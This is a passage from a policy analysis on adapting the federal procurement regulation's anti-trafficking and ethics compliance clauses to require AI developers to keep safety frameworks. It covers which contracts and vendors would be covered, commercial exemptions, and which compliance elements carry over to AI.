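The overhaul's priorities suggest that any new paperwork requirement will need a justification. OMB's examples of progress include replacing a five-page regulation on agencies' written acquisition plans with a one-page tip sheet, and allowing oral plans in some cases.

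### The end of Executive Order 11246

President Johnson's 1965 Executive Order 11246 most clearly shows the risk of relying on an order alone. It barred federal contractors from employment discrimination and required them to take affirmative action. Under Labor Department rules, contractors with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more had to keep written affirmative action programs and update them every year. These programs were compliance plans, required on a much larger scale than the trafficking plans, and a dedicated Labor Department office checked them.

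President Trump revoked the order on January 21, 2025, but let contractors keep following the old rules for 90 days. Agencies then issued class deviations to stop using the related clauses. The model text for Part 22 removes the whole subpart on equal employment opportunity. The programs had a poor audit record even before the revocation. GAO reported in 2016 that about 85 percent of the contractor establishments selected for review in 2015 had missed the 30-day deadline for submitting their programs.

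The legal basis made a large difference to which programs survived. Contractors' affirmative action duties toward veterans and people with disabilities come from statutes, so revoking Johnson's order left them in place, and the model text retains the subparts on both. Poor compliance does not explain why other programs disappeared, because the trafficking plans survived even though they also did badly when GAO examined them.

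Part 22 also gained a subpart during the overhaul that implements Executive Order 14398, *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors*. Agencies introduced the subpart's clause by deviation. The same legal tools that removed one set of duties quickly added another with a very different purpose. An AI order could be reversed in the same way. A hostile replacement might resemble GSA's March draft, which would have stopped AI systems from refusing requests because of their vendors' discretionary policies.

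Not every order will share the fate of Johnson's, since affirmative action had been politically divisive for decades. President Obama's trafficking order is still in force, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation still names it as a basis for the trafficking rules. But that order had broad support, and Congress backed its main requirements with a statute within four months. Support for AI safety measures may also cross party lines, since the Trump administration negotiated the Accord. But an AI vendor deciding whether to build a costly program would have to guess whether that support would last. The White House has already withdrawn a security attestation for software vendors that it had introduced only a few years earlier.

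### Starting with a deviation and legislating later

Given this record, a statute is the best long-term basis for a duty to keep an AI safety framework. The reason to start with a deviation is that Congress may take years to act, while models are improving within months. GSA's AI clause took effect four months after its June draft. The proposed FAR rewrite would make deviations faster still. Schwabe reports that the FAR Council would have five business days to decide on an agency's request for a class deviation, or 24 hours if the request was urgent, and that the agency could go ahead if the Council did not respond.

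An early clause would also show what works. The ethics clause developed roughly this way. The Defense Department first recommended codes of conduct, and its experience helped justify a binding rule for all agencies. Congress then corrected a weakness in the next proposal. An agency could put a framework clause into a few large AI contracts and see which terms vendors misunderstood or could not meet. If Congress acted later, it could work from tested language.

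The strongest objection to starting with a deviation is that legislation might never follow. A deviation binds only the contracts of the agency that adopts it, and a new agency head can rescind it. It may also reduce the pressure on Congress to legislate. The 2006 trafficking program shows how weak such a start can be, since it was dropped after commenters simply pointed out that the statute did not require it.

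Federal law generally requires public notice and comment before a significant procurement policy takes effect, so a deviation that placed major new duties on vendors without this step would be open to procedural challenge. GSA reduced this risk for its AI clause by asking for comments on a draft first, and an agency introducing a framework clause should do the same.

These risks are a reason to prepare the statute at the same time as the deviation. The statute could be short, but it would need to require covered developers to keep and follow a framework, and to state that this duty applies to commercial services. It should also set a deadline for the FAR rule, to avoid a delay like the one that followed the 2022 trafficking law. It should leave out capability thresholds and testing methods, because Congress would struggle to update them. The councils lacked the power to change even the dollar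 thresholds for the trafficking plan when commenters found problems with them.

The annual defense authorization act would be a natural place to enact the requirement. Title XVII passed as part of one, and the fiscal 2026 act already directs the Pentagon to write AI security standards into its contract rules. The resulting clause could go in Part 39 of the FAR. According to Schwabe, the FAR Council is retitling that part "Information and Communication Technology" to prepare for future technology rules.

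## Deciding which vendors and contracts are covered

Whether the trafficking and ethics clauses apply depends on the contract's value and length, where the work takes place and what the agency is buying. Leading AI developers have sold models to agencies for a dollar, through agreements outside the FAR and through other companies. In all three cases, the existing tests miss most of what a safety framework clause would need to cover.

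### The two tests

The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires an anti-trafficking compliance plan when the foreign part of a contract, excluding off-the-shelf supplies, is worth more than $700,000. A $10 million contract with $600,000 of work abroad therefore needs no plan, but a $1 million contract with $800,000 of work abroad needs one.

The ethics test applies to the whole contract, which must meet the $7.5 million threshold and last 120 days or more, according to SamSearch's *3.1004 Contract clauses*. Fred Geldon, a lawyer at Steptoe and Johnson, points out that the minimum duration often excludes quick deliveries of products. The rule for subcontracts is slightly narrower because the work must last more than 120 days.

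Both dollar figures took effect on October 1, 2025, when an inflation rule, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), raised the ethics threshold from $6 million and the trafficking threshold from $550,000. The law requires the FAR Council to adjust statutory thresholds for consumer prices every five years, and the Council adjusts its other thresholds the same way. The Council wants to keep burdensome requirements from spreading to more purchases as the dollar loses value. A dollar threshold for AI would have the opposite problem, because the price of a given level of AI capability has been falling quickly. If the threshold rose with inflation, it would cover fewer and fewer purchases of equally capable models.

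### Why the commercial exemption matters most

A company that qualifies for the ethics clause's commercial or small-business exemption must still have a written code, report credible evidence of the listed offenses, and exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime. But it is exempt from the requirements that most resemble a safety framework: making a senior person responsible for compliance, periodically reviewing its own practices, and assessing its risks.

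The exemption also narrows the reporting duty. Exempt companies must report only offenses connected with the contract that contains the clause, while companies subject to the internal control paragraph must report offenses connected with any government contract they perform.

Most frontier AI vendors would qualify for the exemption, because they sell agencies much the same chatbots and model access that they sell to businesses. A version with minor changes for government can still count as commercial. Agencies must also choose commercial products or services when these meet their needs, under the rewritten Part 12, which covers commercial buying. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul* also directs them to make contractors use commercial components as far as practicable. The Department of Defense began using the new text on February 1, 2026, under its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary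 Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*. Proposed permanent language followed in September, according to Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026).

The small-business exemption could also exclude some companies that train very capable models. The government measures a company's size by its revenue or its number of employees, depending on the industry, so a well-funded laboratory with a small staff or few sales so far might count as small.

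Some AI purchases might be treated as commercial without qualifying for the ethics rule's commercial exemption. Part 12 lets an agency treat a purchase as commercial if it will help defend against a cyber, nuclear or biological attack, among other threats. An agency could use this rule to buy a custom model that searches its networks for security flaws. But the ethics exemption covers only products and services that meet the FAR's ordinary definition of "commercial," so the model's developer would probably still need internal controls.

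The off-the-shelf exemption could treat the same model differently depending on how the developer provides it. An off-the-shelf item must be a supply, so a model that an agency uses through the developer's cloud cannot qualify. The same model might qualify if the developer delivered it unmodified as software for the agency's own servers. A framework clause that copied this exemption could cover the hosted model and exempt the delivered one, even though the developer has less control over a copy it has handed over.

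### The FAR Council's reasons

Federal law generally exempts commercial purchases from new procurement statutes unless the FAR Council finds that an exemption would not be in the government's interest. The Council made that finding for the trafficking law. For off-the-shelf items, the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy, a White House official, must make the finding. The Administrator applied the law's prohibitions to these items, but not its compliance-plan or certification requirements.

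Several commenters wanted to remove the off-the-shelf exemption, or at least stop it from applying to services, where they thought unskilled workers were most vulnerable. One feared that companies running support services on military bases would claim it. The councils replied in the Federal Register that off-the-shelf items are a small subset of commercial items and by definition exclude services. A base-support contractor could therefore claim the exemption for the ordinary goods it supplied, but not for its workers.

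By contrast, the 2007 rule excluded commercial contracts from the ethics clause. After Congress closed the disclosure loophole, the councils applied the clause to commercial contracts but exempted those contracts from the internal control system. This exemption fits a long-standing policy of sparing commercial sellers from terms they would not face in the private market. The policy is reasonable for a company that sells office chairs to agencies, since special controls might cost it more than the sale is worth, but it makes less sense for AI because a safety framework is supposed to govern the decisions a developer makes for the general market.

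The policy also makes a new clause harder to add. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.301 Solicitation provisions and contract clauses for the acquisition of commercial products* limits commercial contracts, as far as practicable, to clauses that implement a law or executive order or reflect customary commercial practice. It is becoming customary for frontier developers to have a framework, but not to promise customers that they will follow it. This is another reason to base the requirement on a statute.

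Part 12 of the FAR also has its own list of clauses for commercial purchases, which includes the trafficking certification. Contracting officers do not have to use clauses that appear only elsewhere in the regulation, so a framework clause placed only in Part 39, the technology part, could miss the purchases it was written for. The Council's proposed rules include tables showing which clauses belong in commercial contracts and which pass down to commercial subcontractors, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*. Drafters would need to get a framework clause listed for both.

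An agency running a pilot has more flexibility because its senior procurement executive can approve additional clauses for commercial purchases. But Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) notes that contracting officers need a waiver to add terms inconsistent with customary commercial practice. The law firm asked what authority GSA had to depart from that practice in its March draft.

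The new Part 12 also generally bars agencies from requiring a vendor to hand over technical information about commercial software that the vendor does not customarily give the public. This rule would not block a request for a published framework, but a vendor could cite it to withhold unpublished test results. The statute should specify whether the rule applies.

### Three real kinds of purchase

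The results below assume that the agency buys an ordinary commercial model and that the vendor does no substantial work abroad for the contract.

| Purchase | Trafficking plan | Ethics code and disclosure | Ethics internal controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneGov offer at about $1 per agency | No | Only if a larger contract behind the offer meets the thresholds | No |
| Defense Department "other transaction" agreement of up to $200 million | Only if negotiated | Only if negotiated | Only if negotiated |
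| Model bought through a reseller | No | Yes for the reseller on a large contract; for the developer, only if its subcontract is also large enough | No |

OneGov is a GSA program that negotiates prices with technology companies for the whole government. In August 2025 GSA announced that OpenAI would offer ChatGPT Enterprise to executive agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price, and Google offered its Gemini models for 47 cents. GSA has since removed Anthropic from its contract programs, as Venable recounts.

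If a hundred agencies accepted a $1 offer, the total would be only $100. The contract could still be covered if it included an option to continue at full price, because officials count options when they estimate a contract's value. The offer might also be part of a larger standing contract that already contains the ethics clause, such as one on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule. Coverage would then depend on how GSA structured the deal. The number of officials using the model and the model's capabilities would not affect coverage.

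GSA can add new terms to offers on the Schedule by sending every seller a "mass modification" to accept. Venable reports that GSA may refuse to extend the contracts of sellers that do not respond, and that it threatened to cut off new orders while enforcing the vaccine mandate. GSA could use a mass modification to add a framework clause to discounted AI offers, whatever their price.

The Pentagon's agreements have the opposite problem, because they involve large sums but fall outside the FAR. In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI an other transaction agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes. The next month it announced awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Congress created this kind of agreement partly to attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. The FAR generally does not apply to these agreements, so neither compliance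 clause is automatically included, even in one like OpenAI's, whose ceiling was more than 26 times the ethics threshold.

The department can negotiate similar duties into each agreement, but a company with a model the military badly wants may be able to refuse. A class deviation would not help, since it changes FAR terms that do not apply to these agreements. If a prototype succeeds, the department may be able to move to production without a new competition, using either another such agreement or a FAR contract. The FAR clauses would apply only if it used a FAR contract. A statute should therefore name other transaction agreements. Otherwise, a framework duty written into defense contract rules could miss some of the most consequential military uses of AI.

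When an agency buys from a reseller, the reseller is the prime contractor. Companies such as Carahsoft hold government contracts through which agencies buy many developers' software. A reseller with a large enough contract must have an ethics code. An AI framework clause with the same structure could require the reseller to write a policy on biological weapons, even though it did not train the model and cannot decide whether to release the next one. The clause would reach the developer only if the duty passed down the supply chain.

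### When the developer is only a supplier

Both clauses flow down to subcontracts, but to different extents. The trafficking clause goes into every subcontract, whatever its value, and into contracts with agents. Its plan requirement applies only to subcontracts that meet the same foreign-work test. In 2013, some commenters thought that including very small subcontracts was too burdensome, while one wanted plans for all service subcontracts above $25,000. The councils kept the thresholds, reasoning that a small subcontractor mainly had to obey the prohibitions and cooperate with investigators, and that this was not too burdensome.

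The ethics clause flows down only to subcontracts that meet its own value and time tests. It defines a subcontractor broadly, as any "supplier, distributor, vendor, or firm" that furnishes supplies or services to or for the prime contractor or another subcontractor. An AI developer can therefore be a subcontractor even if it never deals with the agency. But the clause also describes a subcontract as an agreement to furnish supplies or services "for performance of" a government contract. The result depends on how the developer sells its model:

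- If a reseller orders $10 million of model access for one agency for a year, the developer is probably a covered subcontractor.
- If an engineering firm buys a general subscription for all its staff, and some of them use it on government work, the developer probably is not. The firm bought the service for its whole business.
- If an integrator downloads an open-weight model, it may have no negotiated agreement with the developer and pay nothing. There is no purchase large enough to trigger flow-down.

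Even where the clause applies to the developer, the commercial exemption would probably apply again. Suppose a defense company wins a $50 million contract to build a custom intelligence system around a commercial model. The defense company needs a full internal control system because its own product is not commercial. The model's developer only has to have a code of conduct, exercise due diligence and make the required disclosures.

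GSA's March draft would have gone further by requiring contractors that used another company's AI to secure the government's license from that company, however many tiers down it was. The final clause follows government data instead. A framework clause could similarly require the prime contractor to obtain a commitment from the developer. But a small integrator has little power to make a leading AI company accept new terms, and a developer might receive thousands of slightly different requests for the same document. It would be simpler for the developer to make one commitment to the government that every seller could rely on. The White House's withdrawn security attestation for software had this advantage because the software's producer made it.

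### Covering the developer instead of the contract

A rule could instead cover any developer above a certain size or level of capability, as long as an agency buys its models by some route. The duty would then apply to the whole company. Procurement rules have done this before. Under Johnson's order, a contractor's affirmative action programs covered even staff who did no government work. Section 889 of the fiscal 2019 defense authorization act bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, even if they use it only outside their government work.

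Revenue is the easiest trigger to check because companies already report it to investors or tax authorities. A high threshold would also spare start-ups that could not afford a large safety staff. But a new laboratory might train a dangerous model before it had sold anything, while a large retailer with a weak shopping assistant could be covered. A revenue test would need to apply only to companies that develop advanced models, and to count their parent companies' revenue so that a developer could not avoid the test by selling through a small subsidiary.

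Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a more relevant trigger. The developer can estimate it before training begins, early enough to prepare safeguards. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reporting to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Compute becomes a less reliable trigger as methods improve. A company can reach an old level of performance with less compute, train a small model on a larger one's answers, or improve results by letting a model work longer on each question. An official would therefore need the authority to change the threshold without waiting for Congress.

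Capability is the most relevant trigger for coverage but the hardest to administer. A rule could cover any model that gives substantial help with building biological weapons or can carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. But someone must first test the model, usually the developer. A company whose inadequate tests missed these capabilities could then avoid the duty to have a testing policy. Even careful tests may be inconclusive. OpenAI, for example, could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Capability is better used within a framework, to determine what safeguards a model needs, than to decide which developers must have a framework.

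The main argument for keeping contract-based coverage is that it is familiar and proportionate. Contracting officers know how to estimate a contract's value, and a company can compare the cost of complying with what it expects to earn. A developer-wide duty is harder to justify when the government is paying a dollar. The developer could decline the sale, and a court might ask what the way it treats private customers has to do with federal purchasing. These objections are serious, but the contract's price doesn't measure the model's risk or how much the government relies on it.

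It would be better to use the contract to establish that the government is a customer, and to use facts about the developer to decide whether it must have a framework. The duty would apply when an agency buys a product in which an advanced model is a material feature, whatever the price and with no exemption for commercial purchases. It would fall on any developer that had trained a model above a compute threshold or belonged to a corporate group earning more than a set amount from advanced models. Some state laws combine similar tests. One office could keep a public list of covered developers and record whether each had made the required commitment. Contracting officers already check a list of excluded companies before making an award, so they could check this one too, without judging a model's capabilities. Resellers and integrators would also check the list.

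Open-weight models need their own rule, because the original developer may not be seeking a government contract. An agency could refuse to buy products built on such a model unless its developer had a safety framework, but this would exclude some cheap and useful models. Alternatively, the agency could make the integrator responsible for testing and safeguards in the version it supplies. That would be fairer where the integrator has retrained the model, since retraining can remove the original developer's protections. It would do little about the original release, which anyone could still download.

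## What the two existing clauses say a program must contain

The trafficking clause lists five things every compliance plan must include. The ethics clause requires a code of conduct, a training program and an internal control system with seven elements. An official could check a few of these requirements, such as the ban on recruitment fees or the telephone hotline, in minutes. For most of the others, the company decides how much is enough.

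### The five elements of a trafficking plan

The plan supports nine prohibitions listed earlier in the same clause. The Federal Acquisition Regulation bars contractors, their employees and their agents from forced labor, deceptive recruiting and similar abuses. It also bars them from buying commercial sex during the contract, leaving foreign workers to pay for their own trip home, or providing housing below local standards.

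The plan must include an awareness program that tells employees about the government's policy, the prohibited activities and the penalties for violations. An official can check the training material for those three topics, but the clause does not set the program's length, format or frequency. One commenter on the 2013 proposal wanted workshops before work began and throughout employment. The FAR councils replied in the Federal Register that contractors could include them if they wished. The clause defines "employee" narrowly, as someone who works directly on the contract and has more than a minimal effect on it.

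Employees must have a way to report violations without fear of retaliation. Some commenters worried that contractors would discourage complaints and wanted an independent, confidential system. One wanted each contractor to identify who would run it. The councils left the process to each contractor but required contractors to give all employees the phone number and email address of the Global Human Trafficking Hotline. An official reading a plan can easily check that it includes the number, but will find it much harder to judge whether a worker at a remote site would dare to call.

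The clearest rule in the recruitment and wage plan is that employers may not charge workers recruitment fees. The statute behind the clause banned only unreasonable fees, but President Obama's executive order banned all of them. The councils followed the order, reasoning that any fee makes a worker more vulnerable to debt bondage and that officials would need evidence to judge whether a particular fee was reasonable.

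Even the simple ban on recruitment fees eventually needed a long definition. The 2015 rule did not define these fees, and the councils declined a request to ban travel and administrative charges as well. The current clause lists 13 kinds of cost that count as recruitment fees when they are associated with recruiting, including visas, medical examinations, airfare and equipment charges. A fee counts even if the employer deducts it from wages or a labor broker collects it.

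Other parts of the recruitment and wage plan are looser. Recruitment companies must have trained employees, but the clause does not specify the training. Several commenters wanted contractors to use only licensed recruiters. The councils instead prohibited contractors from using recruiters that break local labor laws, noting that recruiting practices vary greatly between countries. Wages must meet the host country's legal requirements, or the contractor must explain any difference in the plan.

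A housing plan is required only if the contractor or a subcontractor intends to provide or arrange housing, which must then meet the host country's housing and safety standards. The proposed rule would have let contractors explain a departure from those standards, as the executive order did, but the councils removed that option because the statute did not allow it. An official who knows the local standards can therefore check the plan directly against them.

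The last element requires the contractor to have procedures to prevent trafficking by its agents and by subcontractors at any tier and any dollar value. The contractor must also monitor them, detect violations and end its dealings with violators. One commenter suggested that each company should normally monitor only its direct subcontractors. The councils rejected this because public comments had described subcontractors' employees taking kickbacks from traffickers, and those employees would not report themselves.

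The clause does not specify how much monitoring is enough. The councils wrote in the explanation published with the rule that the amount depends on the risk and on whether the prime contractor has access to the site. A prime contractor with access should look for signs of trafficking and inspect any housing. The prime contractor must review the plans and certifications of distant or lower-tier subcontractors and compare them with public audits and other data. When commenters asked for a definition of "due diligence," the councils called it a business decision that requires the contractor's judgment.

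### Fitting the plan to the contract

The clause requires each plan to suit the kind of work involved and how large and complex the contract is. The two factors named in the clause are the number of non-US citizens the company expects to employ and the risk that the contract will involve goods or services susceptible to trafficking. A company that brings hundreds of migrant cleaners to an overseas base should therefore have a more thorough plan than one that sends a few engineers, but both plans need all the minimum elements that apply to them.

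The councils reasoned similarly about the written documents that some workers must receive. They wrote that a professional from one European Union country working in another may need less detail than a laborer from one developing country working in another.

One commenter objected that contractors would not know what a "good plan" was. Another supplied detailed guidance on assessing risk, based on government lists of countries and industries with trafficking problems. The councils replied that the FAR sets general policies and does not include detailed guidance. They passed the suggestion to the State and Labor Departments and referred contractors to a Labor Department toolkit.

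Lawyers can turn the five elements into a checklist fairly easily, as Thompson Coburn's *A government contractors' checklist for building a FAR combating-trafficking compliance plan* (2019) did. But the checklist only repeats the clause's factors for whether a plan is appropriate. An official has the same difficulty, and can easily reject a plan that omits the hotline number but will find it much harder to show that a one-page section on monitoring subcontractors is too thin for a particular contract.

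### Posting the plan for workers

The contractor must post the relevant contents of the plan by the time work starts, both on its website, if it has one, and at the workplace, unless the work is in the field or has no fixed location. If posting is impracticable, the contractor must give each worker the contents in writing.

Companies worried that posting would reveal proprietary information about wages and recruiting, and argued that the proper audience was their employees. The councils answered that the rule does not require the website to be open to the public. They let companies decide which contents are relevant, but thought a summary of all five elements was a logical minimum, with more detail for employees who ask.

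The posting rule therefore does more to inform workers than to expose plans to public scrutiny. This makes sense because a worker knows whether a recruiter charged a fee or an employer took a passport, and a distant contracting officer usually does not. However, employers must provide work documents in a language the employee understands, while the clause has no such requirement for the posted plan. A commenter had asked for a language requirement for hotline notices.

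### The code, the training and the control system

The Federal Acquisition Regulation does not list what the written code of conduct must contain. The contracting officer can extend both the 30-day deadline for the code and the 90-day deadline for the training and controls. The councils made this change in *FAR Case 2006-007, Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2007), published in the Federal Register.

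The councils argued in the Federal Register's *FAR Case 2007-006, Contractor Business Ethics Compliance Program* (2008) that a code gives the government a basis for evaluating a company, helps the company develop its own policies, and is useful for enforcement when something goes wrong. They were responding to a commenter who thought that merely having a code was meaningless. They also let companies use different codes for different lines of business, and required them to make the code available instead of giving each employee a copy.

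The training must reach the company's managers and employees and, as appropriate, its agents and subcontractors. The Justice Department wanted it to cover the False Claims Act, but the councils refused to prescribe topics because contractors might overemphasize whatever the regulation mentioned. Minimum lists do have this drawback, but leaving the topics open lets a company skip an awkward one.

The internal control system must help the company discover improper conduct promptly and ensure that the company takes corrective action. The 2007 rule listed the system's elements as examples. After a request from the Justice Department, the 2008 rule added elements and made the list mandatory. One commenter called the result a burdensome "laundry list," and another feared that companies would treat the minimum as a maximum. The councils replied that the rule set minimum expectations and that competing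 firms were free to adopt higher standards.

### Where the seven elements came from

The councils took the elements from the Federal Sentencing Guidelines, which judges consult when sentencing people and companies for federal crimes. The chapter on organizations dates from 1991. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), when a court sets a convicted company's penalty and terms of probation, it considers whether the company had an effective compliance program. The present description of such a program took effect in 2004, after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate fraud in which it told the Commission to review its guidelines.

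The guidelines have influenced companies well beyond the courtroom. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022) calls their criteria the "gold standard" for designing and evaluating compliance programs. This is the Commission's view of its own work, but the FAR councils plainly found the criteria useful, since the ethics clause's general duties to exercise due diligence and promote an ethical culture repeat the guidelines almost word for word. The table compares the clause's seven elements with the closest parts of the guidelines.

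| Element | Sentencing Guidelines | Ethics clause |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The board oversees the program, a senior person is responsible for it, and whoever runs it has adequate resources and direct access to the board | Someone at a "sufficiently high level" is responsible, with adequate resources |
| Choice of managers | Reasonable efforts to keep people with a record of illegal or similar conduct out of positions of substantial authority | Reasonable efforts not to have managers whose past conduct conflicts with the company's code |
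| Periodic review | Audits to detect crime, evaluations of the program and assessments of risk | The same, plus reviews of compliance with the special requirements of government contracting |
| Internal reporting | A system for reporting crime or seeking guidance without fear of retaliation, which may allow anonymity | A channel, such as a hotline, that allows anonymity or confidentiality |
| Discipline | Discipline for crimes and for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent or detect them, plus incentives to follow the program | Discipline for improper conduct and for the same failures, with no required incentives |
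| Disclosure | Reporting to the authorities is one possible response to a crime | Timely written disclosure of listed offenses to the Inspector General |
| Cooperation | Another possible response to a crime | Full cooperation with government audits, investigations and corrective action |

The largest changes are in the last two rows. Under the guidelines, a company may report a crime and cooperate with the authorities, but a contractor subject to the full control system must do both. The clause is less demanding in other respects. It does not mention the board, and the councils left employee incentives to each company's discretion. The clause's reporting element also omits the guidelines' reference to retaliation, although a separate part of the FAR protects contractors' employees who report certain wrongdoing.

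Several commenters wanted the clause simply to refer to the guidelines, including later amendments, which would let a company build one program and know that it met both standards. The councils preferred to spell out the elements so that contractors would know what to expect. They added that a contractor setting up controls is in a different position from a company accused of a crime, and that some parts of the guidelines do not suit a procurement rule. They still expected the controls to help a contractor if prosecutors later accused it of a crime.

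The clause copies the elements from the guidelines, so it does not change automatically when the guidelines do. This has probably mattered little, because the elements of a compliance program have changed substantively only twice in about 30 years, according to the Commission's 2022 review. Copying would be riskier in a field where good practice changes quickly.

Much of the clause still depends on judgment. The draft told companies to make reasonable efforts to avoid managers who had engaged in "illegal" conduct, but the councils deleted "illegal" because it could cover a traffic violation. When a commenter asked whether a simple questionnaire was enough or whether companies had to interview a candidate's friends and neighbors, the councils said it depended on the circumstances. They were a little more definite about audits, saying that standard business practice consistent with generally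 accepted accounting principles should be enough. Geldon likewise notes that no single approach to the clause as a whole suits every company.

Unlike the ethics clause, the guidelines do not exempt small companies from training and controls. A small company must meet every requirement but may do so less formally. It can train employees at staff meetings, watch for problems while managing day-to-day work, and model its program on a similar organization's. This avoids a cutoff at which all the duties disappear, but it makes it harder for an outsider to judge compliance.

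The guidelines also contain two instructions for courts that the ethics clause lacks. A crime does not by itself prove that a program was ineffective, but a failure to follow applicable industry practice counts against the program. Because of the second instruction, the standard can rise as other companies improve their practices, without any change to the guidelines.

### A list of prohibited acts or a general system

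Several commenters wanted to combine the trafficking reporting rules with the ethics clause. The councils kept them separate because a statute and an executive order set detailed trafficking requirements, with their own thresholds and disclosure rules. They thought combining the two could cause confusion and conflict.

The two clauses also try to prevent misconduct in different ways. The trafficking plan covers recruitment, pay, housing and subcontracted work, where employers are likely to abuse workers. Its requirements make sense only because the government already knew how the abuse happens. The ethics clause mostly describes internal company responsibilities and routines. The same hotline, audits and senior manager could help uncover a bribe, a false invoice or a hidden conflict of interest.

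The trafficking approach is easier for a non-expert to check because an official can compare the plan with a list. But the clause does not expressly require the company to put a senior person in charge, review the plan at set intervals or look for new forms of abuse. The ethics clause requires a responsible person and periodic reviews of the program and of the risk of crime. These duties can help a company find problems that the government did not foresee. But an official cannot tell from the code alone whether the resources are "adequate" or the efforts "reasonable", because that depends on how the company works in practice.

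The approaches can work together because a general system makes someone responsible for finding problems, and specific prohibitions give that person clear standards to enforce. A contractor subject to both clauses could use the same hotline and compliance staff for trafficking and fraud, as long as it met each clause's rules.

### How OMB filled out the short list

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) later gave contractors some of the advice that the FAR councils had left out. It asked for comments on a draft of its *Anti-Trafficking Risk Management Best Practices & Mitigation Considerations Guidance* in December 2016 and issued the final version, memorandum M-20-01, in the fall of 2019. By then contractors had been writing plans under the 2015 rule for more than four years.

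According to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington & Burling, the OMB memorandum added a recommendation that companies put a specific official in charge of their anti-trafficking policies, with authority to assess compliance in their supply chains. OMB acknowledged that the FAR does not require such an official. It also recommended that companies regularly review and update their policies as they learn from experience and best practices develop.

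OMB advised companies to concentrate on the riskiest parts of their supply chains, audit subcontractors, and have ways to assess how those subcontractors use recruiters and whether their reporting channels are good enough. If a subcontractor breaks the rules, the company should make sure the subcontractor corrects the problem, then follow up. This advice is much more useful to a compliance manager than the clause's bare instruction to monitor and detect violations.

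Most of these additions resemble parts of the ethics clause: a responsible official, periodic review and auditing. OMB was in effect adding a general management system to a plan built around prohibited acts. The need for this advice suggests that a company needs more than a list of prohibited acts to know how to run a program.

OMB's recommendations did not become minimum elements. A contractor can comply with the clause without naming a responsible official, but contracting officers may use OMB's best practices when they assess its program. This arrangement is flexible, and OMB can revise a memorandum more easily than the FAR Council can revise a clause. But officials may expect more than the contract requires and lack grounds to insist on it. Agencies can solve this problem by adding duties to a particular contract. The memorandum suggested that they consider doing so in high-risk areas,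 for example by requiring a code of conduct.

The FAR overhaul extends this division between binding rules and advice. Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* (2025) describes how the FAR Council moved explanations and best practices from several parts of the regulation into a separate guide, the FAR Companion. A new compliance clause would probably have to do the same, with a short list of duties in the contract and most of the explanation elsewhere.

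### Whether one plan can cover many contracts

Contractors also asked OMB whether they needed a separate trafficking plan for each contract. OMB replied in the memorandum that multiple plans might be impractical, and encouraged companies to write one company-wide plan and tailor it to specific contracts.

This fits the clause reasonably well, because the reporting process, the ban on recruitment fees and the penalties for employees can stay the same across a company, while wages, housing and subcontractor risks depend on where the work takes place and who does it. The FAR councils made a similar assumption when they estimated that writing a plan would take 24 hours. A commenter thought this was too low, but the councils kept the estimate because a company would write the plan once and update it as necessary for later contracts.

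The ethics program is easier to reuse across contracts because most of it concerns the company as a whole. A company that already has a suitable code, training program and control system can use them for its next contract.

A company that writes one trafficking plan for all its contracts may fail to tailor it to each one. For example, it might promise that all housing will meet local standards without identifying those standards or who will inspect the buildings. A short annex for each contract could supply those details while leaving the rest of the plan unchanged.

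## Turning those elements into contents for an AI safety framework

The trafficking and ethics clauses cover much of what an AI safety framework should include about how a company runs its program: who is responsible, how staff report problems and how the company corrects them. Neither clause helps a company decide when a product is too dangerous to release, which is the main purpose of a frontier safety framework. Laws in California, New York and Illinois fill most of that gap, so a federal drafter could combine those laws with the two clauses.

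### Elements that carry over

| Existing element | Found in | AI counterpart | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior responsibility and adequate resources | Ethics clause | A named senior official who can delay a release | Nearly unchanged |
| Staff training | Both | Training on thresholds, safeguards and how to raise concerns | Nearly unchanged |
| Protected reporting channel | Both | A channel for everyone who works on advanced models | Nearly unchanged |
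| Discipline | Both | Discipline for skipping required tests or disabling safeguards | Nearly unchanged |
| Periodic review and risk assessment | Ethics clause | Review every year and before each major model | With changes |
| Control of subcontractors and agents | Trafficking clause | Oversight of cloud hosts, outside testers and resellers | With changes |
| Corrective action | Both | Fixing, restricting or withdrawing a model | With changes |
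| Posting the plan | Trafficking clause | Publishing the framework | With changes |
| Recruitment, wage and housing rules | Trafficking clause | None | No |

The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires contractors only to put someone senior in charge of their ethics programs. An AI framework should name the post and give its holder the power to delay a release. A compliance manager often learns of a bribe after someone has paid it, but a safety official has to act before a release, when waiting may cost the company a great deal of revenue. "Adequate resources" would also mean more than staff and a budget, because testing an advanced model takes computing power and time that other teams want.

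A good reporting channel would combine the ethics clause's anonymity with the trafficking clause's protection from retaliation. AI staff need both because so few people may know that a team rushed a test that a manager could guess who complained. A company should also discipline managers who skip required tests, but if it punishes honest mistakes in difficult tests, staff will hide them.

Periodic review needs a different schedule. The risk of fraud in a company usually changes slowly, but a single training run can give a model a dangerous new ability. An annual review could come months too late, so the framework should also require one before each major release and after a serious failure.

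Supplier oversight in an AI safety framework has to cover more kinds of company than the trafficking plan, which covers agents and subcontractors who might abuse workers. An AI developer has similar suppliers, such as cloud companies that store its models and outside testers who see them before release. It also has to monitor the companies that sell or adapt its models, since an integrator can remove safeguards by retraining a model. The trafficking clause requires contractors to end their dealings with violators. A developer can cut off a customer who uses the model through the developer's servers, but not someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

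Corrective action has the same limit. A developer can repair or withdraw a model it hosts, but it cannot recall copies that other people hold. A framework for open-weight models must therefore focus mainly on the decision to release them.

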